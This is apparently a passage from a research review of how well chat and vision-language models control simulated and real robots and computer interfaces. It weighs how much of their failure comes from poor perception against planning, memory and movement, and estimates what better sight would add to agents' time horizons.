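The researchers also replaced the images with descriptions of the scene written by Gemini 3.1, the best model they had tested at answering questions about images. A model that gets little from images should do better with a good description, and the older Claude models did. Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 did slightly worse, which suggests that they could extract useful spatial detail that the descriptions left out.

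This test is weaker than one with perfect perception because another model wrote the descriptions using what it saw, not data from the simulator. The descriptions could contain mistakes, and a sentence such as "the plate is left of the stove" is less precise than a coordinate. Gemini's performance fell even more than the newer Claude models' when it worked from text, although a Gemini model had written the descriptions. The loss therefore probably came from putting the scene into words. The test shows that newer models see better than older ones, but not how many more tasks they would complete with perfect sight.

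### Limits that better sight would not remove

Speed is the clearest of these limits. Berman and colleagues estimate that balancing a legged robot in real time requires a decision about every 12 milliseconds. Without extra reasoning, the models took 2.5 to 5 seconds per decision, which is 200 to 400 times too slow. At high reasoning settings, Opus 4.6 and 4.7 typically took 15 to 60 seconds per turn.

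Freezing the simulator removes this limit, yet the humanoid still couldn't stand up, so speed wasn't the models' only problem. The toy tasks also suggest this. Sight hardly mattered in them because the simulator's numerical readings provided nearly all the information a model needed, but every model still did badly at TwinFlipper when it controlled the flippers directly. On average, older models did about as well as newer ones on first attempts, but the newer models did better on later attempts because they were better at changing a failed strategy.

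Longer reasoning rarely helped. On the dog's navigation tasks, Opus 4.6 scored between 37.8 and 40.4 whether it used no reasoning, a large fixed reasoning budget or the maximum setting. Mythos Preview did improve, from 40.2 at a low setting to 54.1 at the maximum. On the toy tasks, newer models did worse when they reasoned more, perhaps because they overcomplicated simple problems.

One navigation task gave the model an overhead map of an L-shaped hallway instead of a camera and required it to submit every movement command in advance. Most models struggled at first but learned the course from practice runs, and Mythos Preview needed only one practice run. Every model failed on a longer course, and Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 did not complete it once, even after twenty practice runs. The researchers designed the task to separate planning from perception. The separation is incomplete, because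 a model that misjudges distances on the map will also plan badly, but a better camera on the robot would not have helped.

The models also made little use of older observations. In the arm tests, the researchers deleted most of the history, keeping the first ten turns and either the last six or the last twelve. Only Opus 4.6 did significantly worse, and some models improved. A model that relies mainly on its last few steps can often still put a plate on a stove, but it would have trouble mapping a building.

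A model can avoid some of the speed problem by writing a program in advance, and Claude is good at this. *Project Fetch* (Ilie, Freeman and Troy, 2026) connected Opus 4.7 to a real Go2 robot dog. The model got the sensors working, wrote a control program, tracked the dog's path and detected a beach ball in about 12 minutes. A team of employees using an earlier Claude model had taken 264 minutes. But when Opus 4.7 tried to make the dog push the ball home, the dog got behind the ball but knocked it with poor control. The employees had also failed to program this, though with some practice they could do it by steering the dog manually, because they noticed when the ball went off course and adjusted.

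### Mistakes with a real robot dog

Berman and colleagues also let models steer a real Go2 robot through an office. They did too few runs to measure success rates reliably, but the failures show how a model can recognise an object and still go wrong.

In one task, the robot dog started about 25 feet from an overturned table marked with a large blue X, facing away from it. The model had to turn the dog, find the table and walk the dog to within a metre of it. Many models stopped too far away. Older ones sometimes walked the dog past the table while reporting that it was getting closer. Grok 4.1 Fast recognised the table in a glass door's reflection but took the reflection for the table's actual position, and sent the dog charging at the door until someone stopped it.

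Opus 4.6 made a similar mistake with a trash can. A crosshair on its camera view helped it notice when it was walking down a hallway at a slight angle. When it came to the can, it reasoned that the can was out of the way because it was left of the crosshair. The can was actually directly in front of the robot dog, which caught a leg in it and dragged it for a couple of metres. An aid that improves aim can thus lead a model to misjudge obstacles.

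Berman and colleagues also asked models to walk one loop around the office hallways using only the camera. Every model failed, whatever harness the researchers used. Some models walked past an opening without turning. Others had not yet entered a corridor but turned again as if they had, and set off in the wrong direction. The researchers blame a combination of vision and memory. Sharper images might reveal a missed opening, but to avoid the mistaken second turn, a model also needs to track its own movement.

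Models also had trouble mapping a building for a drone. For Anthropic's *Project Pilot*, the company Andon Labs tested whether models could write the software for a drone that finds and follows a person indoors. It split the job into five parts and compared the models' software for each with software that its staff had written with AI help. Claude Fable 5 matched the staff's software at least once on four parts, but reached only about 47% of that standard when building a 3D model of the office from video. On the real drone, it mistook a wall for a doorway and flew at it.

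Anthropic argues that only this 3D model is missing, and that an AI model will suddenly be able to do the whole task once it can build one. That may be enough for an occasional success, but Fable 5's average run met the standard on only three of the five parts, so a drone would probably still be unreliable even with a perfect map.

### From Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7

Opus 4.7, which accepts larger images than Opus 4.6, had a similar overall score at steering the simulated dog, but the two models differed more on individual tasks. Opus 4.7 scored 24 points higher at noticing from the camera that a turn was incomplete and correcting it, and 11 points higher at returning to the start from memory. On a task where invisible walls blocked the direct route to a goal, it scored 3%, compared with 15% for Opus 4.6.

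This pattern makes some sense, because better vision could help a model judge whether it has turned far enough, but no camera can show an invisible wall. The model has to infer the wall from its failure to move and then try another way. Berman and colleagues describe the change as better self-correction but weaker replanning.

There is little evidence for any single task, though. Each model made 100 runs per condition across eleven tasks, or about nine runs per task if the researchers divided them evenly, so a 12-point drop on one task could reflect a single run. The comparison also used each model's best reasoning setting, and the two Anthropic models differ in more than vision.

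### When supervision helps a trained policy

In another set of tests, the chat models supervised MolmoAct, a vision-language-action model that had already learned to operate the arm. MolmoAct proposed each movement, and the chat model could accept, adjust or replace it, or give MolmoAct new instructions. Even older chat models completed far more of the 40 kitchen tasks this way than by controlling the arm directly.

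But MolmoAct did worse with every one of these supervisors than it did alone, because they interfered with movements that would have worked. Mythos Preview, the best model at direct control, was a worse supervisor than Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 because it overrode MolmoAct too often.

The researchers then created three new tasks that MolmoAct never completed on its own. Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 now did better than MolmoAct alone, but only Mythos Preview succeeded in a substantial share of its attempts. Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 accepted MolmoAct's proposed movements about as often as on the familiar tasks, which suggests they weren't distinguishing good proposals from bad ones. The exact ranking is uncertain because each model made only 36 attempts.

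Supervision therefore helps when the policy is likely to fail and the chat model can detect this, but it does harm when the policy is competent and the chat model is overconfident. Berman and colleagues add that safety tests of a chat model alone will understate what it can do with a trained controller.

### VoLo

In *VoLo*, Chen, Hadfield and colleagues (2026) got much better results from a different kind of supervision. Their system uses Opus 4.6 to direct π0.5, a vision-language-action model that moves a simulated arm 15 times a second. Opus 4.6 breaks the task into steps and, rather than approving each movement, looks at the scene about every five seconds and decides whether to continue, start the next step or interrupt. If π0.5 picks up an orange instead of a lemon, Opus 4.6 can stop it, give it a new instruction, or call a separate grasping tool that finds the lemon and moves the gripper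 to it.

The researchers tested this on 126 tasks with several steps, such as moving every item except the cans into a bin. On its own, π0.5 completed 12.6%, and the full system completed 41.8%. They then changed one component at a time:

| Version of the system | Tasks completed |
|---|---:|
| Full system | 41.8% |
| Different tools for detecting and outlining objects | 38.5% |
| Camera to one side instead of in front | 36.9% |
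| Opus 4.6 chooses where to put objects, without a specialised pointing model | 36.1% |
| GPT-5.5 instead of Opus 4.6 | 35.5% |
| No grasping or placing tools, only instructions to π0.5 | 35.0% |
| An older policy, π0-FAST, instead of π0.5 | 26.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, a small model, instead of Opus 4.6 | 20.0% |
| Grasping and placing tools, but no trained policy | 17.8% |

The three changes to perception each lowered performance by 3 to 6 points, and of these only the loss of the pointing model had a statistically clear effect. Switching to π0-FAST lowered performance by almost 16 points. Skilled movement therefore seems to matter more here than the choice of vision tools.

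But every version in this comparison still had reasonably good vision tools. The researchers didn't give any version the objects' true positions, which the simulator could have supplied, so the result doesn't show how much perfect perception would add. π0.5 also interprets images itself, and its confusion of oranges with lemons suggests that some perception errors came from the policy. The grasping and placing tools, which can correct such errors, added about 7 points.

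Chen and colleagues provide better evidence about the supervising model. They audited 90 runs, comparing the model's judgments with the simulator's record, and counted 102 errors by Opus 4.6. Of these, 84 were wrong judgments about whether a step or the whole task was complete, and only four were planning errors. Wrong judgments about completion were also the most common errors for the three other models tested. Dong and colleagues also found more checking errors than planning errors when they audited computer-use agents. Checking whether a lemon is in a bowl is state tracking, and in this case the model had pictures from before and after, so poor visual perception may well have contributed to the errors.

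Most of the system's advantage came from noticing failures and recovering. In the same set of tasks, it recovered in 38 of the 70 runs where something went wrong, while π0.5 alone recovered in 11 of 86. On a real arm, the system completed 18 of 42 attempts and π0.5 completed 6.

VoLo probably succeeded where most of Anthropic's supervisors failed because π0.5 started from a low score, which left more room for improvement. Opus 4.6 also left the detailed movements to π0.5 most of the time. The policies may also differ in how well they follow instructions. Chen and colleagues tested a version of π0.5 trained for LIBERO, the benchmark that Anthropic adapted for its kitchen tasks. It achieved 35% of the goals with explicit instructions and 30% with none. A supervisor can't do much by rewording instructions if the policy ignores them. MolmoAct is a different policy, but if it has the same weakness,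 that would help explain Anthropic's results.

### Direct control since GPT-6 Astra

The 5.5% ceiling on direct control was soon out of date for the best models. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. In *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, Williams (2026) links its success with robots to a jump in spatial reasoning, which also showed in the 3D models it made of houses and car parts.

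*An Unexpected Robot Policy* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared Astra with 40 trained policies on RoboDojo, a set of 42 simulated tabletop tasks. Astra received images from three cameras and the positions of its own arms, but no depth readings or object coordinates. It completed 22.5% of its attempts, against 19.3% for the best trained policy. GPT-5.5 completed 0.9% with the same controls, so the controls don't explain Astra's success. Astra's narrow lead over the trained policies is less certain because it received a written description of each task and they did not.

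It succeeded mostly at tasks that depend on understanding a scene. It completed 60% of attempts to arrange digits into the largest number, where no trained policy reached 5%. On tasks that require precision, it managed 4.0%, compared with 16.8% for the best-ranked trained policy. It never succeeded at inserting tubes into a rack.

Zhang and colleagues also disrupted Astra's vision and movements separately, using eight picking-up tasks it had already solved. It still solved all eight with the images upside down, six without the main camera, and three with only one wrist camera. It also solved three when it had all its cameras but its movements landed about 10 centimetres off on average. Losing most of its vision was therefore about as damaging as losing accurate control, although eight runs per condition is a very small test.

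Zhou, Hou and colleagues (2026) found in *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control* that Astra could use depth information, which had done little to help the models in Anthropic's study. They then built a benchmark with simple instructions but difficult movements, such as turning an object while moving it into an exact position. Astra completed 11.1% of the tasks. On real robots it succeeded in 40% of attempts, doing well at basic picking and placing but failing completely at some tasks with tight physical constraints.

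Zhou and colleagues attribute this gap to the difficulty of turning spatial understanding into feasible movement. In a small pilot study with a two-armed robot, *VICTR* (2026) similarly identifies physical execution as the bottleneck. Neither study gave Astra perfect perception, so small errors in judging position could still account for some of the failures that look like clumsiness. Zhang and colleagues say their results don't separate perception errors from execution errors.

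Astra has also changed when it is worth having a chat model supervise a robot policy. *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (Galbot Team, 2026) tested Astra by itself and as a supervisor of the policy π0.5. On ten RoboDojo tasks, Astra completed 26% of attempts by itself and 48% as a supervisor, correcting or replacing only about 14% of π0.5's steps. On ten simpler single-arm tasks, it completed 98% by itself and 92% as a supervisor, while π0.5 alone completed 36%. The policy helped with movements that were difficult for Astra but hindered it on tasks it could already do.

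Better controls and practice also extend what models can do with a humanoid. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) tested models that wrote code to control a simulated G1. The models had five practice runs per task and could keep their notes and programs. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of 100 final runs and Claude Fable 5.2 in 43. Every model walked the robot to its goal in every navigation run. But in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher, the models got only five dishes into the rack, and none got any laundry into the washing machine.

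Direct control by a chat model is still far too slow to keep a robot balanced. In the Galbot team's walking tests, 30 seconds of movement took 250 calls to Astra, averaging about 40 seconds each, so the simulator was paused for more than two and a half hours. Some of the roboticists Williams interviewed think one large model could eventually handle both reasoning and movement. Others expect robots to keep a small, fast model on board, because a large one reacts too slowly to sudden changes and stops working when the internet connection fails.

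## Simulated bodies with perfect sight or perfect movement

Researchers can give an agent perfect perception in a simulator, a test that Berman and colleagues never ran with their robots. Researchers can also make the simulated body carry out every command correctly, so the model only has to choose what to do. Agents still fail about a quarter of household tasks with perfect perception and most tasks with perfect movement.

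### GPT-5.2 with a true list of objects

*PRISM* (Lim, Sun and colleagues, 2026) presents 300 household tasks for five simulated apartments. A language model drafted the tasks, and people carried out each one in the simulator to check that it was possible. Some are direct orders, such as moving a chess piece to the dining table. Others are hints, such as "I'm tired", which should send the agent to the bed. The longest tasks involve at least three objects, often in different rooms. The agent has 60 steps for each task.

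At each step, the agent normally receives a list of the objects in front of it directly from the simulator, instead of a picture. One call to the language model updates a summary of progress and predicts which room to visit next, and another chooses the action.

To measure the effect of imperfect sight, the researchers ran GPT-5.2 on 45 of the tasks and changed the list of visible objects. In two versions, they hid 20% or 40% of the objects at random. In another, a vision-language model identified the kinds of object in the picture. They also ran tests with the true list but with parts of the agent's memory removed.

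| Version | Tasks completed |
|---|---:|
| True list of visible objects | 74% |
| True list with 20% of objects hidden | 72% |
| True list with 40% of objects hidden | 64% |
| Objects recognised by a vision-language model | 62% |
| True list, but no inventory of what each room contains | 60% |
| True list, but no summary of progress | 38% |
| People | 92% |

The agent succeeded on 74% of tasks with the true list and 62% when it relied on a model's sight, so perfect sight would have prevented just under a third of the failures. Each task is worth about two points, so the 12-point difference amounts to five or six tasks, and the difference between 74% and 72% to about one.

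Some of the 26 points may reflect awkward controls, since people failed 8% of the same tasks, mostly by not standing close enough to an object. The agents instead failed by going to a sofa when a tired person needed a bed, moving back and forth between two or three rooms until they ran out of steps, or losing track of a chore after finishing its first part.

Removing the summary of progress lowered performance by 36 points, three times as much as replacing perfect sight with a model's perception. The comparison is a little unfair, because the agent lost the summary completely but could still see, only less well. An agent that saw nothing would presumably complete almost no tasks.

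The 12 points probably understate how much poor sight limits the agent. The vision-language model only had to name types of object, and the simulator supplied the exact identity of every visible object of that type. A single command walked the agent to any object on its list, and the agent always had a correct inventory of each room. It never had to judge a distance or find out where the kitchen was. The test therefore measures the effect of poor reading, while the chat models that drove Anthropic's robots had more trouble with locating.

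### Why a blind spot is worse than random gaps

The agent did slightly worse when a vision-language model identified objects for it than when the researchers hid 40% of objects at random. It also used more tokens, about 212,000 per task instead of 127,000. Lim and colleagues attribute this to systematic errors, because the model tended to miss the objects the task required, such as the refrigerator when the agent had to fill a container.

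Suppose the simulator has a 40% chance of hiding each object at each step, independently of earlier steps. The refrigerator will stay hidden for five steps in a row only about 1% of the time (0.4 to the power of 5). But a vision-language model that doesn't recognise this particular refrigerator may miss it on all five. The agent then concludes that the refrigerator is elsewhere, goes to the wrong room, and bases its later steps on that mistake.

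An average accuracy score is therefore a poor predictor of how much an agent's sight will limit it. A model that recognises 95% of household objects could fail every task that involves a refrigerator.

The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. The two versions differ by about one task, and Lim and colleagues don't say what share of objects the vision-language model missed, so it may have missed more than 40%.

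### Correcting one mistake at a time

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) used true information more selectively in *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, which tested three navigation agents in simulated homes. When a run failed, they went back to a single error, replaced the agent's output with a correct one, and let the agent continue from there. If the run then succeeded, they counted that error as a cause of the failure. If several errors qualified, they blamed the earliest.

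On randomly generated instructions, perception caused between 25% and 30% of each agent's failures. Actions that departed from the agent's own plan caused 26% to 31%, planning errors about 24%, and memory errors 16% to 20%. The researchers' main method finds many more failures, but it is designed to find a balance of causes, so its counts don't measure how common each cause is.

The share for perception is close to the share of GPT-5.2's failures that perfect sight would have prevented, even though the agents and tasks were different. This is better evidence than labels alone, because each correction turned a failed run into a successful one. It is still imprecise, because the "correct" perception came partly from an image-tagging model that makes its own mistakes, and correcting a later planning error might have made some of the same runs succeed.

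### A body that cannot fall over

In the opposite experiment, the model has to work from pictures but controls a body that moves reliably. *HumanCLAW* (Siyao, Gu and colleagues, 2026), a project by Meta and four universities, gave nine vision-language models control of a simulated humanoid. Every half second of movement, the model receives a first-person picture and text notes about its recent steps. It chooses a command, such as how far to walk, how much to turn or how low to sit, and a separate system generates the movement. The body can't lose its balance, but walls stop it and it can knock things over.

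The 1,218 episodes take place in 41 furnished houses, and the instruction is always to find an object, go right up to it and sit on it. To pass the finding stage, the model must report seeing the target while the target covers at least 100 pixels of the 512-by-512 picture. To pass the next stage, the model must choose to stop within 20 centimetres of the target. In the 597 episodes where the target is a bed, couch or toilet, the model must also end up sitting on it. The table shows five of the nine models.

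| Model | Target came into view | Model noticed it | Stopped beside it | Sat on it |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemini-3.1 | 69.9% | 64.9% | 42.4% | 16.8% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 67.7% | 58.1% | 28.7% | 11.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 63.2% | 55.1% | 13.9% | 3.4% |
| Claude 4.8 | 55.7% | 32.6% | 8.6% | 1.5% |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 59.1% | 46.8% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

The first two columns show how often a model overlooked a target in plain view. Gemini-3.1 noticed the target in 93% of the episodes in which it appeared, and GPT-5.5 in 87%. These are good results, because a target of 100 pixels fills less than 0.04% of the picture. Siyao and colleagues conclude that recognition is largely solved, which is fair for the best models, but Claude 4.8 noticed only 59% of the targets that came into view.

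Across all nine models, about half of the episodes failed at the finding stage. The researchers used fixed rules to assign a cause to each failure. The most common cause, at 38%, was poor exploration, in which the model wandered without bringing the target into view. In 23%, the target appeared but the model never mentioned it. Less common causes included walking up to the target without turning to face it (10%) and getting stuck against furniture without detecting it (9%).

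Perfect recognition would remove the 23% and raise the share of episodes in which models find the target from about 50% to 61%. But the models reached only 32% of the targets they found. If that rate stayed the same, perfect recognition would add only about four points to the share of targets reached.

Gemma-4-31B found no more targets with notes covering its last 100 steps than with notes covering its last ten, or about five seconds, so its poor exploration probably wasn't caused by forgetting which rooms it had searched.

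### Is body awareness a kind of perception?

Siyao and colleagues argue that the models mainly lack "embodied self-awareness", the ability to keep track of where their body is, whether it has arrived and what it has just hit. They reason that vision-language models learn to describe pictures, so they never learn to predict what their own movements will do. In one episode, the humanoid's arm knocks over a chair that was clearly visible a few frames earlier, and the model doesn't register the contact. GPT-5.5's body was touching something other than the floor on 43% of its steps.

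Whether this ability is separate from perception depends on what the failures involve. The researchers examined 3,706 runs in which a model noticed the target but did not reach it. The last column of this table is an interpretation, not part of their labelling.

| What went wrong | Share of failures | Ability most involved |
|---|---:|---|
| Stopped too far away, believing it had arrived | 30% | Locating |
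| Arrived but kept going | 20% | Locating and state tracking |
| Lost sight of the target, or found it too late | 17% | Memory and planning |
| Got stuck but kept walking forward | 14% | State tracking, or touch |
| Moved freely without getting closer | 10% | Choosing actions |
| Claimed to see a target that had left the view | 9% | Reading |

Perception accounts for 9% of these failures if it means only recognising what is in the picture. The total rises to 39% with the cases where a model misjudged the distance and stopped early, and to 73% with those where it failed to detect that it had arrived or was stuck. Siyao and colleagues are right that recognition is not the bottleneck, but their broader claim that perception is not the bottleneck holds only on a narrow definition of perception.

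Failures to sit down are harder to classify. The models failed to sit in 513 of the 726 episodes in which they had stopped beside a seat. In 58% of these failures, they lowered the body into empty air. A forward-facing camera can't show a seat behind the body, however sharp the picture. A person also turns away from a chair to sit down, but remembers where it was and feels it against their legs.

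The humanoid had no sense of touch, and the models received no information about the position of its limbs. Siyao and colleagues concede that the models may therefore have lacked an input rather than an ability. Proprioception, the sense of where one's limbs are, usually counts as a human sense alongside sight and touch. On that view, the models were missing a sense, and sensors in a real robot's joints and feet could supply some of it.

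Missing senses can't fully explain the results, though, because models with the same camera and no sense of touch performed very differently. Gemini-3.1 got within 20 centimetres of the target in 44.7% of episodes and stopped there in 42.4%. GPT-5.5 got that close in 27.7% of episodes but stopped there in only 13.9%, so it failed to stop about half the times it reached the target.

Models also fail to use information that is in the picture. Before certain commands, a separate check tests one narrow point using only the current picture, such as whether the body has arrived. Removing this check cut the number of test episodes in which Gemma-4-31B reached the target from 27 to 2 out of 100, while the number in which it found the target fell only from 58 to 51. The current picture must often have contained enough information to avoid the mistake. Showing the model ten pictures instead of one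 cut its arrivals from 27 to 13, so more visual information doesn't necessarily help.

Body awareness, as Siyao and colleagues use the term, thus seems to combine locating and state tracking with senses the models lacked. The simulator already records the distance to the target and every collision, so the researchers could give the models both as text. If success then rose sharply, the missing information was the main problem; otherwise, the models can't use such information well. A compass and cursor helped models drive Anthropic's robots, which suggests that success would rise at least somewhat.

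### Describing blocks or planning with them

A model that fails when it plans from pictures may still see well enough for the task. *Isolating Perception for Multi-View Planning under Occlusion-Induced Partial Observability* (Nguyen, Kayan and colleagues, 2026) tested this with photographs of real blocks. The model gets front and side views of a starting arrangement and a target arrangement, and must list the moves that turn the first into the second.

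The researchers compared three ways of dividing the work. In the first, the model does everything. In the second, the model combines the two views into one formal description, and an ordinary planning program works out the moves. In the third, the model only describes the stacks in each view, while one program resolves conflicts between the views and another plans the moves.

| Blocks | Model | Model does everything | Program plans | Programs combine views and plan |
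|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 6, some hidden behind others | Gemma-4-31B | 1% | 0% | 97% |
| 6, some hidden behind others | Gemini-3.1-Pro | 73% | 71% | 100% |
| 20 | Gemma-4-31B | 2% | 2% | 22% |
| 20 | Gemini-3.1-Pro | 29% | 93% | 100% |
| 100 | Gemma-4-31B | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 100 | Gemini-3.1-Pro | 1% | 3% | 84% |

In the six-block test, a block may seem to rest on the one in front when it actually rests on one hidden behind it. Gemma described the individual views almost perfectly but combined them poorly, and it failed even when a program did the planning. The two views conflicted on 31% of block positions. One of them was always right, but Gemma and a Qwen model chose the right one only 50% to 61% of the time.

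Gemini-3.1-Pro chose correctly in more than 90% of conflicts, but each problem contained three or four on average, and one wrong choice could ruin the plan. At 92% accuracy per conflict, the chance of getting them all right is about 73%, close to the model's actual success rate.

The weak point changes with the number of blocks. At 20 blocks, Gemini struggled mainly with planning, since its success rose from 29% to 93% when a program did the planning instead. At 100 blocks, it again needed help combining the views. Gemma left out most of the positions at 100 blocks. It recovered only about 10% of them, although about 92% of those it reported were correct. The blocks also look smaller in the 100-block photographs and their number labels are harder to read, so higher resolution might help.

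Nguyen and colleagues treat combining views as separate from perception, though a person who walks around a table would probably call it seeing. In the six-block test, sharper pictures would not have shown which view Gemma should rely on, but a program with a few rules about stacking did. Those rules suit blocks, where each position holds exactly one object, and a kitchen would need a much more complicated set.

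### Small models that misname obstacles

Smaller models may be a counterexample to the claim that recognition is largely solved. *VLAN* (Hu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested navigation for people with disabilities and for robots, using street and indoor scenes reconstructed from video. The same obstacle can affect each user differently. A low barrier that a humanoid robot can pass may be dangerous for a blind person and impassable for a wheelchair user.

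The researchers checked whether each model correctly named the type of obstacle and whether its proposed movements succeeded. The last two columns here come from dividing their published percentages.

| Model | Both wrong | Named obstacle correctly | Success when name was right | Success when name was wrong |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 63.4% | 28% | 17% | 12% |
| Molmo2-8B | 61.4% | 15% | 33% | 28% |
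| Llama-3.2-11B | 58.7% | 21% | 21% | 26% |
| Idefics3-8B | 34.2% | 25% | 59% | 54% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 30.1% | 30% | 57% | 57% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 23.6% | 39% | 68% | 61% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 21.4% | 45% | 64% | 61% |

The three weakest models got both the obstacle and the movement wrong in 59% to 63% of cases. No model named the obstacle correctly even half the time, so recognition is not solved for models of this size.

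These results don't show that poor recognition caused the models' failures. Every model did about as well when it misnamed the obstacle as when it named it correctly, and in 40% of all cases Idefics3-8B misnamed the obstacle but still succeeded. The success rates match the benchmark's results for a drone, and one reason naming made little difference is that the drone flew above the obstacle on 71% of the test routes. The smallest model avoided collisions on 95% of its flights but succeeded on only 13%, which suggests that it often failed to head for the goal. Hu and colleagues caution against treating their four combinations of right or wrong naming and success or failure as causes. A fairer test would use only routes where the obstacle matters and tell the model what the obstacle is.

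### What simulators leave out

The pictures in most of these experiments are cleaner than a real robot's. Glare and reflections can make a model see objects that aren't there, as when Grok 4.1 Fast saw a table in a glass door. The scenes in *VLAN* come from real video and include some poor lighting. The combined score of the best model, InternVL3.5-8B, fell from 0.43 in daylight to 0.37 at dusk. The model scored 0.30 on 30 real-world routes, compared with 0.43 on the full simulated test, but 30 routes are too few for a reliable comparison.

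Real homes also contain piles of objects that partly hide one another. Weaker models might cope badly with these piles, since they left out about nine tenths or more of the positions when given photographs of 100 blocks.

*HumanCLAW* lacks touch, and *PRISM* doesn't require it, because an agent with a free hand can pick up any movable object within 1.5 metres. Nothing slips, sticks or turns out to be heavier than it looks. A real robot would have to notice such problems by touch or sight, so both its movement and its perception would fail in ways these tests can't measure.

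*PRISM* comes closest to testing a sensor fault. It hid objects at random, much as a camera might occasionally drop a frame, and this did little harm at 20%. A smeared lens or misaligned camera would cause the same error on every step, which is more like the vision-language model's blind spots.

Success rates in these experiments would almost certainly be lower in real homes, but the share of failures caused by poor sight could rise or fall, because movement would get harder too. To reduce the gap between simulation and reality, *RoboBench* (Luo, Fan and colleagues, 2025) bases its questions largely on data from real robots. Models' scores for perception, and for judging where to grasp or move, strongly predicted how well robot policies built on those models handled objects. This supports a larger role for perception than the *PRISM* result does. But models that perceive well tend to be better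 in other ways too, and *RoboBench* measured the policies' success on CALVIN, which is also a simulated benchmark.

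## Forecasting what better perception would add

Forecasts of AI agents often extrapolate their time horizon, which is the length of the tasks they can complete with a 50% success rate. A task's length is how long it takes a skilled person. The measure comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) estimated that the best models had a horizon of about 50 minutes on software and research tasks, and that the horizon had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. The horizon reflects the difficulty of the tasks rather than the agent's working time, since agents usually finish such tasks several times faster than people.

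Agents' time horizon was far shorter on tasks that involve operating a screen. If poor perception explains that gap, fixing it could give agents about two years' worth of progress at once.

### How far computer use lagged in 2025

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, published in July 2025, compared AI agents' time horizons on software tasks with those on other kinds of task. For the original software estimate, METR had timed people on tasks lasting from one second to 16 hours, had agents attempt the same tasks, and fitted a curve to how the agents' success rate fell as tasks got longer. The time horizon is the task length at which that curve crosses 50%.

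The comparison used existing benchmarks and published scores instead of new experiments. For OSWorld, METR had only overall scores, which don't show how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, so it used the slope from the software tasks. With that slope, about 0.6, doubling a task's length multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8. An agent with success rate *s* on tasks of length *t* has a horizon of *t* × 2^(*L*/0.6), where *L* is the natural logarithm of *s*/(1 − *s*).

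The median OSWorld task took people 112 seconds. METR divides such times by 0.7236, the share of tasks people completed, which gives about 155 seconds. In spring 2025 the top score was 42.5%, according to Epoch AI. If every task had taken 155 seconds, that score would imply a horizon of 109 seconds.

METR found time horizons of 50 to 200 minutes or more for software, mathematics and science questions, with doubling times of two to six months. Horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter but growing at a similar rate, which put them about two years behind. METR warns that the result from any single benchmark is noisy.

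Tesla's driving system improved much more slowly, doubling about every 20 months. At that rate a 40-fold improvement takes nearly nine years, compared with under two years at a four-month doubling time. Driving was the only domain in the comparison where the AI moved a physical object, so robots may not follow the software trend. But a car also has to predict other drivers and react at once, so Tesla's slow progress doesn't show that machine vision in particular improves slowly.

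Length was a poor predictor of difficulty for videos. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 81.7% of questions correctly on videos under two minutes and 67.4% on videos of 30 to 60 minutes. METR therefore left video out of its main comparison. It suspects that a question about a long video does not take many more steps to answer than one about a short video. If so, errors build up with the number of steps an agent must get right, and looking at more images does not by itself cause more failures.

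### Was poor sight the reason?

Thomas Kwa, who worked on both METR studies, later gave poor perception as one reason for the computer-use gap. The July comparison had suggested poor tools only as a hypothesis, citing the 75% figure for inaccurate clicks in OSWorld.

METR also pointed out a problem with this explanation. Agents lagged by roughly the same amount on WebArena, a benchmark of website tasks, even though they received the page's underlying text and structure instead of an image. Something other than weak visual perception can therefore hold agents back this much.

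The measure itself may be part of the answer, because a horizon compares agents with people, and people find things on a screen very quickly. If a person needs one minute for a task because the answer is obvious at a glance, an agent that succeeds half the time gets a one-minute horizon, even if a person working from the page's code would need much longer. People also do well on these tasks. *OS-Omni* cites human success rates of 88% on WebArena and 72% on OSWorld.

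Gaps of this size also appear where poor vision is unlikely to be the main problem. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares time horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with OpenAI and Google data on internal research work. At 80% reliability, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. Naam attributes the difference to the messiness of real work. The extrapolated horizons are uncertain because they depend on converting a general index of benchmark scores into METR's units.

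Errors in the human times probably don't explain the computer-use gap. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested a systematic error as large as the differences between individual people and found that it moved software horizons by a factor of 2.3. An error of that size could reduce a 40-fold gap to about 17-fold.

### The horizon without perception errors

A simple model can be used to estimate roughly how much an agent could gain from better perception. Suppose errors that ruin a run occur at a constant average rate *r* per minute of human working time. The chance of completing a task of length *t* is then *e*^(−*rt*). This chance falls to one half when *t* = 0.693/*r*, which is the agent's time horizon, so halving the error rate doubles the horizon.

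Suppose perception causes a share *f* of these errors. Perfect perception would remove that share, so the error rate would fall from *r* to *r*(1 − *f*) and the horizon would grow by a factor of 1/(1 − *f*).

The model fits METR's early software results reasonably well. It predicts that an agent with a one-hour horizon at 50% reliability has a 19-minute horizon at 80% reliability, and Epoch AI reports that METR's estimate was around 15 minutes. Dong and colleagues' audit of failed runs provides suitable values of *f*, because it labels the earliest decisive error in each run.

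| Source of the share | Failures from perception (*f*) | Growth in horizon |
|---|---:|---:|
| Audit by Dong and colleagues, grounding errors only | 7.4% | 1.08 times |
| Same audit, adding failed actions that the agent repeated | 36.9% | 1.6 times |
| OSWorld in 2024, any failed run with an inaccurate click | 75% | 4 times |
| Needed to close a 40-fold gap | 97.5% | 40 times |
| Needed to close a 100-fold gap | 99% | 100 times |

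If horizons double every four months, removing grounding errors would equal about two weeks of ordinary progress. Removing the repeated failed actions as well would bring the gain to under three months. Even using the 2024 click figure, which overstates how many failures misclicks caused, the gain would be only eight months, and agents would still be behind by a factor of ten.

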